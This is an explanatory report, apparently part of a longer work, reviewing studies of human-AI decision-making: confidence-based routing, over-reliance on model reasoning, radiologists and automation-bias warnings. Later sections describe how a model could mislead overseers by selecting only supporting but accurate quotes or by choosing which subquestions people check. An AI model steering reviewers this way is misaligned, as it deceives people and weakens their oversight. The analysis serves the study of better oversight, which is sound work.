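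The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Crowd workers who did their own research were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using people's answers for those sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

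This is confidence-based routing, in which the model's confidence determines who decides each case. Compared with using the model for everything,

gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − model's accuracy on them).

Here people received 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 points more accurate on them, for an overall gain of 1.6 points. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

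The researchers then tested what to show the people who received the uncertain sentences. One group had no help, and nine others saw different parts of the model's output. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups. The study does not report the last figure, which follows from the others.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
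|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The quotes helped when the model was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped more when the model was right, but led people to rely on it far too much when it was wrong. A wrong verdict with a confidence score also made people significantly less accurate. A wrong verdict alone appeared to do some harm too, but the effect was not statistically significant.

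Another group saw two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, much like a one-round debate. They were right 64.9% of the time, which was not clearly different from the rate with no help. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the outputs because there was so much to read.

The best display depends on how often the model is right. If the rates in the table held for other sets of sentences, showing people only search results and quotes would give the highest accuracy when the model was right on fewer than about 74% of the sentences. Above about 76%, using the model's verdict without asking anyone would be more accurate. Showing people the model's reasoning and verdicts would be best only between those two rates.

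### Why the benefit faded with practice

Jain and colleagues next collected more answers from people who saw only search results and quotes. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. That is 2 points higher than the 89.3% reached by sending the same sentences to people without help. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the people with quotes could have taken part in earlier rounds, so some were more practiced.

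In a later round, with more practice, individuals without help were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. Routing to a majority vote of these people gave an overall accuracy of 90.3% without help and 90.5% with search results and quotes, so the quotes no longer made a detectable difference. Showing the full output, including a confidence score, now lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

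A likely explanation is that practiced people had learned to find good evidence themselves. A well-chosen quote can save a beginner from a mistake, since she may not know what to search for, but it adds little for someone who would have found the same page. The model was still right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so people lost more accuracy by following it as they improved.

Paying people more for accuracy didn't solve the problem. In a separate test, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. When the model was wrong, those who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than people without help.

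### When confidence doesn't show who is right

Routing helped accuracy much less in a May 2026 follow-up by Xu and colleagues, who had earlier tested people and GPT-5-mini on Humanity's Last Exam. They assembled 1,886 questions that tested knowledge, fact-checking, understanding of long texts and the ability to detect deception. They left 300 easy factual questions out of the routing test because the model got almost all of them right. They used some of the remaining questions to set the routing rules and 952 others to test those rules.

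On those 952 questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and people's majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing method reached 69.3%, or about four more right answers than GPT-5-mini. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the study was too small to detect it reliably.

On 8.9% of the questions, only the people were right, so even a perfect router would have reached 77.8%. Actual routing achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain, because GPT-5-mini's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. This is a serious weakness for overseeing AI, because people may need to catch a model that is trying to deceive them.

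Sending the model's low-confidence questions to people helps only if people do better than the model on those questions. They did in the DeepMind study, but in the follow-up, low confidence mostly identified questions that were hard for everyone. When Xu and colleagues selected the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, the model was right on 37.7% of them and people without help were right on 28.4%. By the routing formula, sending all of those questions to people would have lowered overall accuracy by about one percentage point.

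The researchers also tried showing people the model's two most likely answers to these questions, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose to 38.3%, about the same as the model's. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the model had right and 5.3 points on those it had wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People also tended to choose the first answer shown, even when the second was correct.

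Other signals might work better than the model's confidence. Xu and colleagues found that people were good at noticing manipulation and familiar kinds of fraud, while the model was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. A router could send people the types of question they have a good record on, however confident the model is.

If the chart contains no sign of trouble, the model may be very confident that the man is stable. A router that relies on the model's confidence would then never ask for the opinion of the nurse, who disagrees because she has noticed something the chart doesn't show.

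### People who overrate their own information

People can also lose accuracy by giving too much weight to what they found themselves. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) asked online participants whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned money for accuracy. The AI's only help was a probability that the statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated 80% were true.

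The researchers compared the accuracy of people who saw the model's probability that a statement was true with the accuracy of following that probability alone. When the probability was 50%, following it was no better than guessing, but people were right 62% of the time. At 24%, calling the statement false would be right 76% of the time, while people were right about 73% of the time. The model's estimate should therefore determine the answer when it is below about 33% or above about 69%, and people should decide the rest.

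Agarwal and colleagues then tested several policies on new participants.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the model's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the estimate | 72.3% |
| The model | 73.3% |
| The model when confident, otherwise people without the estimate | 74.7% |
| The model when confident, otherwise people with the estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between the model and people worked better than having either decide them all. Showing people the model's estimates for their share of the cases added almost nothing, because an estimate near 50% contains little information.

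People made too little use of the model's estimates because, according to the researchers' analysis, they overrated their own information, not because they undervalued the estimates. Suppose a participant starts with no view, and her web search justifies odds of 2 to 1 that a statement is true. The model's independent estimate is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. She should multiply the two and end up at 1 to 2, a 33% chance. If she treats her search as justifying odds of 6 to 1, she ends up at 6 to 4, or 60%, and overrules the model even though she gave its estimate the right weight.

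Participants' own ratings also suggest overconfidence. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16% were false, and of those they called definitely false, 29% were true. The conclusion that people weighed the AI's estimates correctly is less certain, because it depends on assumptions about how they combined the two kinds of information. If that conclusion is right, telling people that a model is reliable won't help much, and they instead need to learn how often they themselves are wrong.

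The over-reliance in the DeepMind study doesn't contradict this, because Agarwal and colleagues' participants saw only a number, which is easier to overrule than a verdict with written reasoning. The DeepMind participants also sometimes relied on the model too little. Even when they saw its full output, they were wrong on 14% of the sentences it had judged correctly.

The case for involving people weakens as models improve. The experiment used GPT-4o without web search. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best policy would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than using the model alone. They calculated this from how the original participants responded to each probability, without running a new experiment.

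### Explanations that radiologists can check

Experts may benefit more from a model's reasoning because they can compare it with what they see. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's output in one of three formats.

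| Format | Accuracy compared with working alone | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was clearly more than chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find the model's errors. But radiologists who saw the reasoning gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. These error rates come from only four to seven cases per format, and some radiologists might have made the same mistake without GPT-4.

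GPT-4 itself was more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 80% of cases right, compared with 75% when it gave one diagnosis. When it listed several diagnoses, the first was right in 65% of cases. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for these differences. But it had no significant advantage when they compared only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. That comparison leaves out the cases in which the format changed whether GPT-4 was right, so it may miss part of the benefit.

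The results for lists suggest that more options don't necessarily make people more open-minded. The researchers propose that a list of five may look complete, so a physician stops considering diagnoses that aren't on it.

Showing the verdict without the explanation can still mislead people. In the mammogram experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, a bare label misled even very experienced radiologists after ten correct suggestions had established the supposed AI system's credibility. The advantage of the quotes in the DeepMind study may therefore depend on leaving out both the verdict and the reasoning.

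### Warning physicians about doubtful advice

A hospital that shows the model's verdict could add a warning from another source. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this on 72 physicians with training in AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

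Half of the physicians also saw two warnings. One gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes. The other was a traffic light for each recommendation, based on its average rating from three models made by different companies. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange otherwise.

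Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the warnings made no difference on the three cases with sound advice, they raised scores on the other three by about 15 points, a large benefit from something that takes seconds to read. But an overall score can't show whether the warnings also made physicians doubt good advice. The same physicians also saw both warnings, so the trial can't show which one helped.

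The traffic light may also work less well in ordinary use. The researchers planted the errors, so the models that rated the advice hadn't made those mistakes themselves. When errors aren't planted, different models often make the same ones. Three models given the same chart could all wrongly conclude that the man is stable and show the nurse's doctor a green light.

### Who chooses the evidence?

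A model that selects the evidence people see still influences them when its verdict is removed. The ward model's four reasons are all facts from the man's chart. If the hospital deleted the word "stable" and kept those four facts, a doctor would probably reach the same conclusion.

A model can mislead a reader with accurate evidence by selecting what to show. Suppose each relevant web page supports a claim 70% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false. A reader who starts at 50% and sees three supporting pages, picked at random, should become 84% sure of the claim. Now suppose a model reads ten pages and shows the reader only three that support the claim. It would find at least three supporting pages in almost every case if the claim is true, and in 83% of cases if it is false. The reader should then be only 55% sure. Checking the quotes one by one wouldn't reveal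 the problem, because every quote may be accurate.

DeepMind's fact-checking model had learned to look for evidence on both sides, so its results don't show what would happen with a model that selects quotes to win an argument. But the selection was useful, because people who saw the search results without the selected quotes did about as well as people without help (68.7% compared with 67.3%). A hospital or developer therefore can't avoid the risk of one-sided quotes just by showing people everything the model found.

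Researchers could measure the risk by having a model choose quotes for a randomly assigned answer, as in a consultancy, and showing people only the quotes. If people switched to the assigned answer as often when it was wrong as when it was right, hiding the argument would not have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

A model can also mislead people by choosing which questions they consider. Xu and colleagues tested a method in which GPT-5-mini divided a problem into smaller questions and gave people those it was unsure about. The method helped with long texts, but none of the final answers on the deception tests were right. For example, when the task was to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the smaller questions could all be about the gardening advice.

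Rewriting the argument in neutral language would solve only part of the problem. A second model could remove flattery and confident wording, and a limit on the number of claims could keep the first model from overwhelming the reader. But a neutral list of four reassuring readings would still be one-sided. Duller prose might also make people less willing to accept any argument, right or wrong.

Checking a model's answer against outside sources is more useful when the person chooses what to check. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers online may have gone wrong by confirming only the claims it made. Someone who first considers what she would expect to find if the answer were wrong, and then looks for it, relies less on what the model chose to mention.

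On a ward, the hospital can decide in advance which facts to show the doctor. Many hospitals already have staff record the same vital signs for every patient, including breathing rate, pulse and alertness. If the man's breathing rate has risen from 16 to 22 breaths a minute and the model left this out of its four reasons, a fixed display would still show it. The display could also include the nurse's rating of how worried she is.
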